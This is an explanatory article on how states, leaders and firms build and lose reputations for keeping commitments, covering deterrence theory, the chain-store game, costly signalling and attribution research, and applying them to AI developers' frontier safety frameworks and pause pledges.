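# How states, leaders and firms gain and lose reputations for keeping commitments, and what this means for AI developers' safety pledges

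## What it means to have a reputation for keeping a commitment

A state, leader or firm has a reputation for keeping commitments when others expect it to keep them because of its past behavior. A commitment is a stated promise to do something, or not to do it, when keeping the promise may later hurt the interests of whoever made it. Political scientists have studied such reputations mostly in wars and crises, and economists in markets. The subject has also become relevant to AI since 2023, as companies that build advanced AI have begun to publish commitments about what they will do if their systems become dangerous.

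President Barack Obama had called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. In 2013, after an attack with such weapons, he threatened air strikes but did not carry them out. The Hudson Institute's *The Deeper Crisis Behind the Afghan Rout* treats the episode as the conventional example of a credibility crisis. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Scholars disagree about how much such episodes lower onlookers' expectations of an actor, and on which issues.

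### A belief that other people hold

*Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler, 2020), a review of a decade of work, defines reputation as "beliefs about an actor's persistent characteristics or tendencies based on that actor's past behavior". *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, 2022) adopts this definition word for word. If a government expects its neighbour to fight because the neighbour has just moved three divisions to the border, that expectation rests on present evidence rather than on reputation. A record of past behaviour becomes a reputation only when somebody infers a lasting tendency from it.

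A reputation consists of observers' beliefs, so an actor can try to influence it but cannot control it. Two audiences may also interpret the same act differently. Casler, writing on the political science blog Duck of Minerva after the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021, warned against assuming that allies and adversaries draw the same inferences as American officials would. He notes that after the American defeat in Vietnam, Soviet officials did not all conclude that the United States had lost its credibility or would no longer fight for its core interests. Strictly speaking, an actor has a separate reputation with each audience for each trait.

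Observers also have to decide whose tendency an action reflects. When a president acts boldly, for example, other governments have to judge whether they have learned something about that president or about the country and whoever governs it next. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) describe this as a foundational question that the field had left open.

### Resolve, reliability, honesty and competence

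Resolve is the willingness to bear costs to reach or defend a goal. Scholars who study crises use the word more narrowly. In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) follow the political scientist Jonathan Mercer and define it as the extent to which a state will risk war to achieve its objectives. In their view, it depends on how much the state values what is in dispute and how much the cost of fighting matters to it, neither of which outsiders can observe directly. Reliability is the tendency to keep promises to others.

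A leader can have a strong reputation for resolve and none for reliability. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, concedes that the United States could not scare other countries the way Hitler could. Hitler had a formidable reputation for resolve, but he lost his reputation for reliability in March 1939, when German troops marched into Prague less than six months after the Munich agreement and the British and French governments stopped believing his promises.

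Honesty is different again. It concerns whether an actor means what it says at the time. Schelling remarks that nations have bluffed, but have also made sincere threats and changed their minds when the time came to act. A government that bluffs is dishonest, while one that changes its mind was honest but lacked resolve. In both cases outsiders see only a threat that was not carried out, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from being unable to tell the two apart.

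Competence is the ability to carry out one's plans well, and Casler distinguishes it from reliability in discussing the Afghan withdrawal. President Joe Biden had campaigned on leaving Afghanistan and did so, so observers would probably conclude that he keeps his word. The scenes in Kabul could still hurt his reputation, and his country's, for competence and good judgment. Judgments of reliability also depend on which commitment is being considered. Biden kept a promise to American voters. The Afghan government that fell had relied on American support for twenty years, but the Hudson Institute's commentary points out that the United States had no treaty obligation to defend it.

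Researchers have studied some of these traits more than others. Jervis and his co-authors criticize the field for fixating on resolve and neglecting other kinds of reputation, as well as the psychology of the people who perceive them. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo list studies of reputation for honesty and its role in alliances, sovereign debt and economic sanctions, but resolve in military crises remains the most studied topic. This makes it harder to apply the research on states to companies, whose promises rarely involve a willingness to fight.

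### What makes a commitment credible

Credibility is how likely observers think an actor is to keep a particular commitment. An actor's reputation applies across many situations, but its credibility may be high for one commitment and low for another. In Casler's account, credibility depends on the actor's capabilities (whether it can do what it said), its interests (whether doing so would serve it when the time comes) and its reputation (what its past suggests about its tendencies).

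Schelling's best illustration holds two of these constant. He wrote that nobody doubted federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. The army and the government's past were the same in both cases, but observers attributed different interests to the government. Ability can also vary separately. Casler allows that leaving Afghanistan might have strengthened American credibility in Asia by freeing resources for use there. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, similarly distinguishes the interests at stake in a given region from an inherent willingness to use force and accept losses. It suggests that the withdrawal could have clarified American interests without harming that willingness.

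This division is useful but not sharp, because interests are hard to see and one of the few ways to estimate them is to look at what the actor did last time. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that when a government backs down, observers conclude that it cares little about the issue or is very reluctant to fight, and they may then remember this as a fact about its interests and forget the incident. An official who says "they do not care enough about those islands to fight" may be reporting a reputation without mentioning the past.

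Reputation is only one way to make a commitment believable. In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) groups the methods into reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. Schelling's example of the first is Chiang Kai-shek, who moved a large part of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, where evacuation under fire would have been very difficult. Observers could predict that those troops would fight if attacked without trusting Chiang's character. Reputation works by changing future payoffs, since an actor that expects to lose future trust by breaking its word has a reason to keep it. Reputation therefore matters most when the actor remains free to break its commitment.

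### Threats, promises and deterrence

Slantchev treats both threats and promises as conditional moves, in which an actor announces what it will do depending on what the other side does. In a threat, the actor says it will harm the other side for doing what the actor wants to prevent, and in a promise, it says it will reward the other side for doing what the actor wants. Either can be used for deterrence, which discourages the other side from acting, or compellence, which gets it to act or to stop.

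An assurance is a promise not to do harm, or to stop doing it, if the other side complies. Every threat meant to change someone's conduct needs one. "Stop or I will shoot" gives the listener no reason to stop unless they believe that stopping will prevent the shot. Theorists have given assurances less attention than threats. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) observe that most scholarship attributes successful coercion to power and a reputation for resolve, but that this explanation does not fit the meager American record of success. A reputation for carrying out threats may do little to persuade a target that it will be spared if it complies.

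Scholars distinguish general deterrence, which discourages challenges before a crisis begins, from immediate deterrence, which discourages an attack once a crisis is under way. The Argentine invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 shows why. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, the Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, concluded from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain settled colonial disputes by negotiating and would not respond with force. He drew this inference before the invasion, and it proved wrong when Britain fought. Someone who studied only the weeks between the landing and the arrival of the British task force would find no direct evidence that Britain's past had influenced anyone's decisions, although it had helped to cause the crisis.

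### Schelling's claim that commitments are interdependent

Most of the later research is organised around an idea of Schelling's. He argued that governments commit themselves to defending places of modest value because their threats depend on one another. In his account, the United States had to tell the Soviet leaders that it would react in one place because otherwise they would not believe that it would react in another.

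Schelling reasoned that deterrence works through the adversary's expectations. The adversary cannot see intentions, so it predicts from conduct, and it sorts places into classes. If the United States gave up one member of a class it had always claimed to protect, the Soviet leaders would revise their forecast for the rest. Schelling gave a deliberately absurd example in which the United States let the Soviet Union take California and then attacked in full force when it reached for Texas. The Soviets, he wrote, could sue for breach of promise, since the Americans had as good as told them that Texas was available. A government that understands this has a reason to fight for a place it would not otherwise think worth a war. Once the adversary knows the government has this reason, it finds the original threat easier to believe.

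Schelling thought that nobody could confidently have guessed in May 1950 what the United States would do if South Korea were attacked. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had described a defence perimeter that left South Korea out, though he had also mentioned obligations through the United Nations. Whoever decided on the invasion apparently miscalculated. Schelling concluded more generally that a commitment is more a prediction than a policy, an estimate of what a government will do in a contingency it has not planned for. President Harry Truman made the interdependence argument himself when he justified intervention by saying that failure to respond would be "an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere". Because so little had tied the United States to Korea beforehand, the Soviet leaders learned something about American resolve from the decision to fight that they could not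 have learned from American treaties.

On this view, a commitment may be meant to influence someone other than the party it protects. Schelling wrote that when China attacked India in 1962, any American pledge to help was a general one rather than an obligation to the Indians, and that its purpose was to restrain China and preserve confidence in American deterrence as far away as Europe. America's reputation with Soviet and Chinese leaders mattered most.

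American officials acted on this reasoning in Vietnam, with heavy losses. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth*, cite a 1965 Defense Department memo that attributed 70 percent of the justification for staying in the war to protecting the country's reputation. Yet the thesis had spread because its logic was persuasive, and it had been little tested. In its strong form, it holds that how a state treats one country in a dispute over territory in Asia shapes what a different country expects of that state in another kind of dispute in Europe. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think that reputation matters, but they say that this broad claim rests more on assumption than on argument. Schelling himself doubted that the United States could ever identify itself with Pakistan as it did with Britain, however many treaties it signed. Later critics went further and denied that backing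 down creates a reputation for weakness at all.

### Safety pledges and frontier safety frameworks

An AI safety pledge is a developer's public promise to take or avoid some action to limit harm from its systems. The most detailed pledges appear in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that name dangerous capabilities and set out the safeguards a developer will apply when a model reaches them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed by December 2025 and finds nine recurring elements.

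| Element | What the developer sets out | Policies, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The abilities at which a model would pose severe risk | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft of the numerical parameters that make up the trained model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access to dangerous capabilities and on their use | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will stop releasing a model | 9 |
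| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building one | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate what the model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight from inside or outside the company | 12 |
| Updating | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

The thresholds typically concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" level, at which a model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, at which it needs them even during development. Some policies use firmer language than others. In its policy, Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the risk cannot be mitigated, whereas xAI outlines thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

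These documents were originally voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The law makes promises harder to ignore, but developers still draft the contents and decide how much to promise.

A pledge to pause is a promise of self-restraint, and keeping it takes resolve. It applies when a developer has an unusually capable model without the safeguards to match, which is also when the developer is likely to lose the most sales and ground to competitors by stopping. Similarly, a government that stands by a distant ally accepts a loss now to keep an earlier promise. Research on crises bears on whether outsiders can learn how much loss an actor will accept. Research on alliances, debt and firms bears on whether those who rely on promises learn whom to trust, and what happens to the actors they stop trusting.

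The comparison with deterrence fails in one respect. A state whose deterrent threat works doesn't have to fight, because the other side stays away. A developer that has pledged to pause, however, moves closer to the threshold for pausing as it makes progress. Until it reaches that threshold, keeping the pledge takes little sacrifice, so observers learn very little about whether the company would honour it.

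If the company then carries on, observers face the ambiguity Schelling noticed in threats, and some further ones. Its managers may have meant the pledge but decided that keeping it meant giving up too much, or they may never have meant it. Their tests may have missed the capability, which would be a failure of competence. They may also have revised the policy before the model reached the threshold, as all twelve frameworks allow. People will probably count that revision as a breach if they took the original text as a promise to the public, but may not if they took it as a working document.

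## How a record of behaviour changes what others expect

Outsiders who see a company abandon a pledge, or a government back down from a threat, usually can't tell why it did so. But they can compare how likely a committed actor and an opportunist would each be to behave that way. If the two likelihoods are nearly the same, the episode should barely change their minds. Most formal theories of reputation start from this comparison. Theorists call the hidden trait observers try to infer, such as being committed or opportunistic, the actor's type. They also assume that actors know others are watching, and that some want to be mistaken for another type.

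### Learning from a single test

Bayes' rule is the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose an observer gives a firm a 50% chance of being committed to its pledge and a 50% chance of being an opportunist. The firm then faces a cheap test, an occasion on which keeping the pledge costs it very little. Committed firms keep the pledge 95% of the time in such a test, and opportunists keep it 90% of the time. If the firm keeps it, the chance that it is committed becomes

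(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.475 / 0.925 ≈ 0.51.

The numerator is the chance that the firm is committed and keeps the pledge, and the denominator is the total chance that it keeps the pledge, whether or not it is committed. The observer's belief that the firm is committed has risen from 50% to about 51%.

Now suppose that keeping the pledge would require a large sacrifice, so that committed firms keep it 90% of the time and opportunists only 20%. The observer's belief that the firm is committed rises to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%, if the firm keeps the pledge, and falls to 0.05 / 0.45, or about 11%, if it doesn't. A firm would have to pass 28 of the easy tests in a row to gain as much trust as it gains from passing this one, even if each easy test counted as independent evidence. A test builds a reputation only if committed firms are more likely to pass it than opportunists,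 so a long clean record can be weak evidence if everything in it was easy to do.

Observers learn more when a firm fails an easy test than when it passes one. In the example, opportunists fail the test twice as often as committed firms (10% against 5%), so a failure lowers the observer's belief that the firm is committed from 50% to 33%.

The observer's starting belief matters too. Someone who was 90% sure that the firm was reliable would still be 53% sure after seeing it break the pledge in the costly test. Someone who started at 10% would reach only 33% after seeing it keep the pledge. Two governments can therefore watch the same act, reason about it correctly and still disagree about how reliable the actor is.

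Resolve comes in degrees, so models of crises usually place governments along a scale instead of sorting them into two types. As *Revisiting Reputation* explains, a challenger's demand sets a cutpoint on this scale, and governments with resolve above it reject the demand while those below it accept. Later challengers know which side of the cutpoint a government was on, and they ask for more from one that gave way. (Goldfien and colleagues extend this reasoning to choices that leaders make at home.) The size of the demand matters here as cost did in the example of the firm. Almost any government would refuse to hand over its capital, so challengers learn little from that refusal. They learn much more when a government risks war over a minor demand.

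These calculations treat the opportunist's behaviour as fixed, but an opportunist that expects to be rewarded for looking committed will keep its word more often.

### The chain-store game

The economist Reinhard Selten studied this problem with a game in which a chain store with a monopoly faces a series of potential rivals, who decide in turn whether to enter its market. When a rival enters, the monopolist can give way or start a price war that hurts both. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) use the following payoffs. If a rival stays out, it gets 0 and the monopolist gets *a*, a number above 1. If the rival enters and the monopolist gives way, the rival gets *b*, a number between 0 and 1, and the monopolist gets 0. If the monopolist fights, the rival gets *b* − 1, which is a loss, and the monopolist gets −1.

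Selten showed that the monopolist cannot frighten off later rivals by fighting the first few if everyone knows its payoffs and the number of rivals. The monopolist has nobody left to deter when it faces the last rival, so it gives way. The last rival will therefore enter whatever happens, which means that fighting the second-last rival achieves nothing either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier rival, so every rival enters and the monopolist never fights. Yet fighting early seems the obvious way to deter later rivals, and Schelling made the same argument about Korea.

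Kreps and Wilson added the assumption that rivals see a small chance that the monopolist is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to giving way, perhaps because it has low costs or because its owner enjoys being tough. A "weak" monopolist has the payoffs listed above. If it ever gives way, it reveals that it is weak, and every later rival enters. With many rivals still to come, it would rather lose 1 in a price war than lose *a* each time a later rival enters, so it fights as a strong monopolist would. The rivals expect this and stay out.

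Even a very small suspicion that the monopolist is strong can keep a rival out. When *n* rivals remain, including the one about to decide, that rival stays out if it puts the chance of a strong monopolist above *b* to the power *n*, and enters if it puts the chance below that. For *b* = 0.5 and *n* = 10, the threshold is 1/1,024, so a rival that puts the chance at one in a thousand stays out.

The threshold is this low because rivals would learn so much from each fight. A rival enters only if it expects the monopolist to fight with a probability of *b* or less, since otherwise it would lose money on average. A strong monopolist always fights, so by Bayes' rule, each price war after an entry must multiply everyone's belief that the monopolist is strong by at least 1/*b*, which is a doubling when *b* is 0.5. A belief of one in a thousand cannot double ten times, because it would exceed 100%.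 At most ten rivals can therefore find it worthwhile to risk entry, however many the monopolist faces.

Kreps and Wilson work through the game for *b* = 0.5 and an initial belief of one in ten. The table shows their case, with the probabilities of fighting calculated from their formula.

| Rivals left, including this one | Belief needed to stay out | What the rival does | What a weak monopolist does if the rival enters |
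|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1/32 or less | Stays out | Always fights |
| 4 | 1/16 | Stays out | Fights 78% of the time |
| 3 | 1/8 | Enters | Fights 33% of the time |
| 2, after a fight with the previous rival | 1/4 | May do either, as belief is now exactly 1/4 | Fights 33% of the time |
| 1 | 1/2 | Enters, unless a second fight has raised belief to 1/2 | Gives way |

While five or more rivals remain, both types of monopolist would fight. If a rival entered by mistake and met a price war, the others would therefore learn nothing about the monopolist's type, and their belief would stay at one in ten. The monopolist's reputation protects it in this phase without growing, because rivals know how much it would reveal by giving way.

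Near the end, too few rivals remain to repay the cost of a fight, and the weak monopolist begins to give way some of the time, fighting just often enough that a fight leaves the next rival undecided about entering. If weak monopolists always gave way to the third-last rival, a fight at that stage would show that the monopolist was strong, so a weak one would want to fight after all. If they always fought, the next rival would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway, so a weak monopolist would have no reason to fight.

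Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached similar conclusions in a companion paper, using a range of monopolist types where Kreps and Wilson had two. They also showed that the effect can survive even when every rival knows the monopolist is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it. A weak monopolist may then fight to protect its reputation with rivals who, as far as it can tell, may still be unsure whether it is weak.

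The result changes when both sides have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single rival that can enter repeatedly and might be the kind that enters whatever the monopolist does. Each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first, and both can take losses even when each is almost certainly weak. They compare this to the game of chicken. Two great powers watching each other for signs of weakness probably resemble this version more than the original, where one long-lived firm faces rivals that each get one chance to enter.

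Kreps and Wilson concede that reputation is powerful in their game because they made it easy to lose, with a single retreat destroying it for good. They also suspect that a theorist could produce almost any outcome by choosing the right small doubt for observers to have. Theorists can't work out from game theory alone which doubts real observers have, so anyone who applies the theory has to find that out some other way.

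### What a patient player can secure

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result about a long-lived player facing a series of opponents who each play once and have seen everything that happened before. Suppose these opponents see some chance, however small, that the long-lived player is a type that always plays one fixed way, the one it would choose if it could bind itself in advance. Then in every equilibrium of the game, a sufficiently patient player earns nearly as much as if it had bound itself.

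The proof uses a counting argument, as in the chain-store game. Each time opponents doubt that the player will act as the committed type would, but it does, the probability they assign to its being that type rises by a sizeable factor. This can happen only a limited number of times before they are convinced enough to respond as if it were committed. For a patient player, the losses before that point matter little.

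The theorem concerns the player's payoff. Opponents may never reach the right belief about the player, who may be an opportunist throughout. The theorem also assumes that opponents see past play accurately. In some later models they see it only imperfectly, and reputations gradually fade.

Fudenberg and Levine assume that both sides move at the same time. They have to modify the result when one side moves first, because different strategies can then look identical from outside. For example, a rival that stays out of the chain store's market never finds out whether the monopolist would have fought.

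### When keeping a promise pays

In a simpler theory, everyone knows that the firm cares only about money, so there are no hidden types. The firm keeps its word because its customers will leave if it doesn't.

Let *p* be what the firm earns in each period from being trusted, and *g* the one-off gain from breaking its promise. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the firm puts today on money it will receive one period later. If it breaks the promise, it gains *g* now and loses *p* in every later period. Seen from today, those losses add up to δ*p* + δ²*p* + δ³*p* and so on, which comes to δ*p*/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise pays as long as

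*g* ≤ δ*p* / (1 − δ).

With *p* = 10, the firm resists any temptation up to 90 if δ = 0.9, but only up to 10 if δ = 0.5. The weight δ depends on the firm's chance of survival as well as its patience, because a firm that may not be around next period has less to lose. If a firm values next year's money at 95% of this year's but has only an 80% chance of still being in business, δ falls to 0.76 and the limit to about 32. Poor detection also lowers the limit, so a firm with δ = 0.9 that expects customers to notice a breach only half the time resists temptations only up to 45.

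The same condition appears in the chain-store game once the monopolist discounts the future. Fighting costs it 1 and keeping rivals out is worth *a* per period, so fighting can pay only if δ is at least 1/(*a* + 1). Kreps and Wilson find that a weak monopolist with a lower δ gives way to the first rival that enters.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, used this reasoning to ask why firms deliver the quality they promise when no court will make them. They assumed that customers can't judge quality before buying, that they know which firm they bought from, and that they tell one another at once if a firm cheats, after which nobody buys from it again. They showed that the threat of losing all its customers doesn't keep a firm honest under perfect competition, because the price only just covers the cost of making a good product. An honest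 firm then earns nothing extra from its customers' trust, so *p* is zero and it cheats. Customers foresee this and will pay only for the lowest quality, so nobody makes the better product even though people want it.

Firms therefore keep such promises only if they charge more than the costs they could recover by leaving the business, because the extra profit gives them something to lose. Klein and Leffler credit the idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned higher wages because people trusted them with precious metals.

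Their formula uses an interest rate *r* but is equivalent to the condition above, because δ/(1 − δ) equals 1/*r*. At an interest rate of 5% per period, cheating is more profitable than honesty only if it gains the firm more than 20 times the profit it earns from trust in each period. A period in their model is the time until the customer buys again. At a yearly rate of 5%, the multiple is therefore 20 if customers buy once a year, but only about 1.6 if they buy once in ten years, because the rate over ten years is about 63%. Firms that sell bread thus have much more reason to protect their customers' trust than firms that sell roofs, unless roof customers talk to people who are about to buy a roof.

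On this theory, a firm's record reflects the temptations it has met so far more than its character. A firm with a limit of 90 will keep a hundred promises that it could have broken for a gain of 50, then break the next one if the gain is 100. Someone who knew *g*, *p* and δ could predict this without looking at the record. Outsiders seldom know these numbers, so the record still helps them, but mainly for promises about as tempting to break as the old ones.

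### Tying hands and sinking costs

An actor that needs others to believe it immediately doesn't have time to build a record, but it can send a costly signal, an act whose downsides would deter an uncommitted actor from imitating it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders do this. They can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that will bring audience costs, a penalty from their own public, if they fail to follow through.

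Money a leader has already spent is gone whether or not they later fight, so it doesn't change what they will want to do. It is evidence of resolve only because a leader with little resolve would have been less willing to spend it. A leader who ties their hands does change their later choice, because backing down will then hurt more. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signalling from commitment in this way, after political scientists had often confused the two.

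In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, because they bear sunk costs every time but audience costs only if someone challenges them and they retreat. Tying hands also carries a greater risk of war, since a leader who has made retreat painful may face an opponent who won't retreat either. Leaders in the model never bluff with either kind of signal, which Fearon admits is a puzzle, because real leaders sometimes do.

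Slantchev (2005) argues in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops both sinks costs, because the money is spent whatever happens, and ties hands, because it improves the chance of winning a war and so makes fighting more attractive later. When the model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that Fearon's pair is incomplete. A cost can fall now or later, and it may or may not depend on whether the actor follows through, which gives four combinations. Quek adds instalment costs, which the actor will bear later whether or not it follows through, and reducible costs, which it bears now but can recover by keeping its word, like a deposit. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost.

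Quek then tested all four in experiments. Sunk costs, tied hands and instalment costs made a commitment more credible only when the costs were high. When they were low, the signal did no better than a free one. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. The results for the other three fit the idea that a signal should persuade very few people if almost anyone could send it.

### When everyone wants to look resolved

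Past behaviour is weaker evidence when actors want to look resolved. In the costly test above, opportunists kept the pledge 20% of the time. Suppose they learn that people are watching and that trust will be valuable, so they keep it 70% of the time. An observer who sees the pledge kept now raises their belief that the firm is committed from 50% to only 56%, rather than 82%. If opportunists keep it 90% of the time, as committed firms do, the observer learns nothing about which type of firm they are watching.

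A customer who wants a sound product gets one whether the firm is honest or an opportunist protecting its reputation, and may not care which. The opportunist becomes a problem when its incentives change, because nobody can tell from its record that its behaviour is about to change too. In the chain-store game, a rival can watch the monopolist for a very long time without learning what it will do at the end.

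Schelling argued that a government's known concern for its reputation makes its threats easier to believe. The chain-store model supports him as long as many more challenges lie ahead. But the same concern also makes each stand harder to interpret. A Soviet observer who believed that the United States was fighting in Vietnam largely for its reputation could reasonably expect it to fight again wherever it thought its reputation was at stake, but would have learned less about how much it cared about any particular place.

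Observers also don't see a fair sample of tests. Fearon (2002) argues in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that challengers decide whether to start a crisis partly on what they already believe about the defender. A government that looks resolved deters less motivated challengers, so those it does face tend to want something badly enough to risk war. Fearon concludes that once a crisis has begun, the most credible threats should fail more often than others.

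James Fearon offers an explanation for a dispute over how often deterrence has worked. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successes in 58 crises in which a state tried to deter an attack on another country. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten of those cases as real deterrence encounters, and found at most two successes among them. Lebow and Stein had excluded many cases because the threats did not seem serious, and Fearon argues that this left them with the challengers who were hardest to deter. A government's failures in crises may therefore be a poor guide to how many challenges its reputation prevented.

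## How observers explain a kept or a broken commitment

Theorists who model reputation assume a number for how often an opportunist would keep its word. Real observers have to estimate it, mostly by asking why the actor behaved as it did. Psychologists call the answer an attribution, which is dispositional if it cites the actor's character and situational if it cites the circumstances. Only dispositional attributions change a reputation, because the circumstances may be different next time.

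### Character or circumstances

The psychologists Edward Jones and Keith Davis proposed in 1965 that people infer a trait from an act when the actor chose it freely and most others would have done something else. A diplomat who insults the host at a reception reveals more about their temperament than one who is polite, because the job demands politeness. Jones and Davis also thought that people look at the effects that set an act apart from its alternatives. If a company withdraws a dangerous product that was also losing money, onlookers can't tell whether it cared about the danger.

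Harold Kelley added in 1967 that people compare an act with other acts, asking whether others do the same in that situation, whether this actor does the same to everybody, and whether it does so repeatedly. If a government misses a debt payment and its neighbours default in the same year, lenders will tend to blame the world economy. If it defaults alone and has defaulted on many lenders before, they will blame the government. If it has always paid everyone except one bank, they will probably suspect that something was wrong with that bank's loan.

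Kelley later described how people weigh several possible causes of one act. They give the actor's character less weight when they can see another good reason for the act, and more when the actor had to overcome an obstacle. By this principle too, a kept commitment reveals more about character when keeping it required a sacrifice.

People make too little allowance for circumstances when they explain what someone did. Jones and Harris (1967) gave students essays for or against Fidel Castro and asked what the writers believed. Students thought that those who wrote favourable essays liked Castro more, even when they knew the writers had been assigned a side, although the gap was smaller than when the writers had chosen freely. Psychologists call this tendency to attribute acts to character when circumstances explain them the fundamental attribution error, or correspondence bias. If observers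 made this error consistently in politics, they would see a leader as weak even when the leader had no choice but to retreat.

### Mercer on allies and adversaries

Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), argued that whether observers make the error depends on whether they like the act. In his account, they explain unwelcome acts by character and welcome ones by circumstances, much as people who dislike a rival group assume that it had no choice when it does something decent. On his definition, a government has a reputation only if observers explain its conduct by its character and then use that judgement to predict what it will do next. In a crisis, a government wants its adversaries to give way and its allies to stand firm. Adversaries and allies may each do either, which gives four cases.

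| | Stands firm | Backs down |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Unwelcome, so observers credit its character and think it resolute | Welcome, so observers credit the circumstances and do not think it weak |
| Ally | Welcome, so observers credit the circumstances and do not think it resolute | Unwelcome, so observers blame its character and think it weak |

An adversary can therefore earn a reputation for resolve but rarely one for weakness, and the reverse is true of allies. Mercer concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. A commentary from NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, interprets him as meaning that a state cannot acquire the reputation for resolve it wants.

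The table alone does not justify such a strong conclusion. A government that stands firm still impresses its adversary, and one that retreats still disappoints its allies, and both are reasons to fight. Mercer's advice also depends on observers making little use of these judgements in the next crisis, and only the record of actual crises can show whether that is true.

Mercer's account also has observers revise their beliefs in only one direction, which conflicts with Bayes' rule. Suppose a government sees a 50% chance that its adversary is resolute. It expects a resolute adversary to stand firm nine times in ten and an irresolute one four times in ten. By Bayes' rule, its estimate should rise to 69% if the adversary stands firm and fall to 14% if the adversary backs down. Mercer's observer makes the upward revision but stays at 50% after a retreat. Over a series of crises, this observer's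 estimate can only rise, so it will eventually regard any adversary that sometimes stands firm as resolute, however often that adversary retreats.

By then the observer clearly sees fighting as normal for adversaries, so a retreat is the unusual act that, according to Jones and Davis, people put down to character. Mercer could reply that he is describing biased people rather than ideal reasoners. The political scientist Paul Huth welcomed Mercer's book for offering the first clear theory of reputation that does not rest on rational choice. But biased people still have a view of what is normal. Herzberger (1979), in *The Attributor's Unprompted Use of Strength and Direction of Consensus Information*, had participants read about everyday situations and imagine that they or an acquaintance had responded in a desirable or undesirable way. Without prompting, participants estimated how most people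 would behave, and they gave more situational explanations when the act matched the majority. If people judge foreign governments in the same way, a retreat where most governments would have fought should damage a reputation even with an adversary who is glad of it.

Some adversaries have reasoned in the opposite way to Mercer's observers. Shannon and Dennis (2007), in *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation*, studied how militant Islamists interpreted American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world from the 1980s onwards. The militants welcomed superpower retreats but still took them as signs of weakness, and when a superpower stood firm, they found reasons not to think it resolute. Shannon and Dennis explain this by motivated bias, the tendency to believe what one wants to be true. People who mean to fight a superpower have a motive to think it weak. The Argentine foreign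 minister also drew a lasting lesson from concessions he liked when he inferred from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight for the Falklands.

Such cases show that Mercer's pattern is not universal, but not how common the exceptions are. Shannon and Dennis agree with Mercer that wars for reputation are futile, but for a different reason. They argue that fighting may not change the mind of an audience that has already decided an actor is weak.

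### Why a lie counts for more than an honest act

Observers who attribute an act to character still have to decide how much they can infer from it. John Skowronski and Donal Carlston argued in 1987 that this depends on the trait. Thieves pay for most of what they take home, so seeing someone pay at a till is very weak evidence of honesty. Honest people hardly ever steal, so one theft is strong evidence of dishonesty. For ability, by contrast, one impressive success is stronger evidence than one failure, because strong chess players sometimes lose to weak ones through carelessness, but a weak player almost never beats a grandmaster.

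A broken commitment can look like dishonesty or incompetence. If people decide that a firm never meant to keep its word, many kept promises may not make up for the breach. If they decide that the firm tried and failed, later successes can outweigh the failure. An actor caught breaking its word therefore has a reason to claim incompetence.

Pleading good intentions may not help professionals much after a mistake. In *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis*, participants judged car mechanics and physicians who either solved a problem or made a mistake. They formed good impressions of those who succeeded and bad impressions of those who didn't, and the experts' intentions only made these impressions stronger or weaker. If people see a company mainly as an expert, good intentions may not save its reputation after a serious failure.

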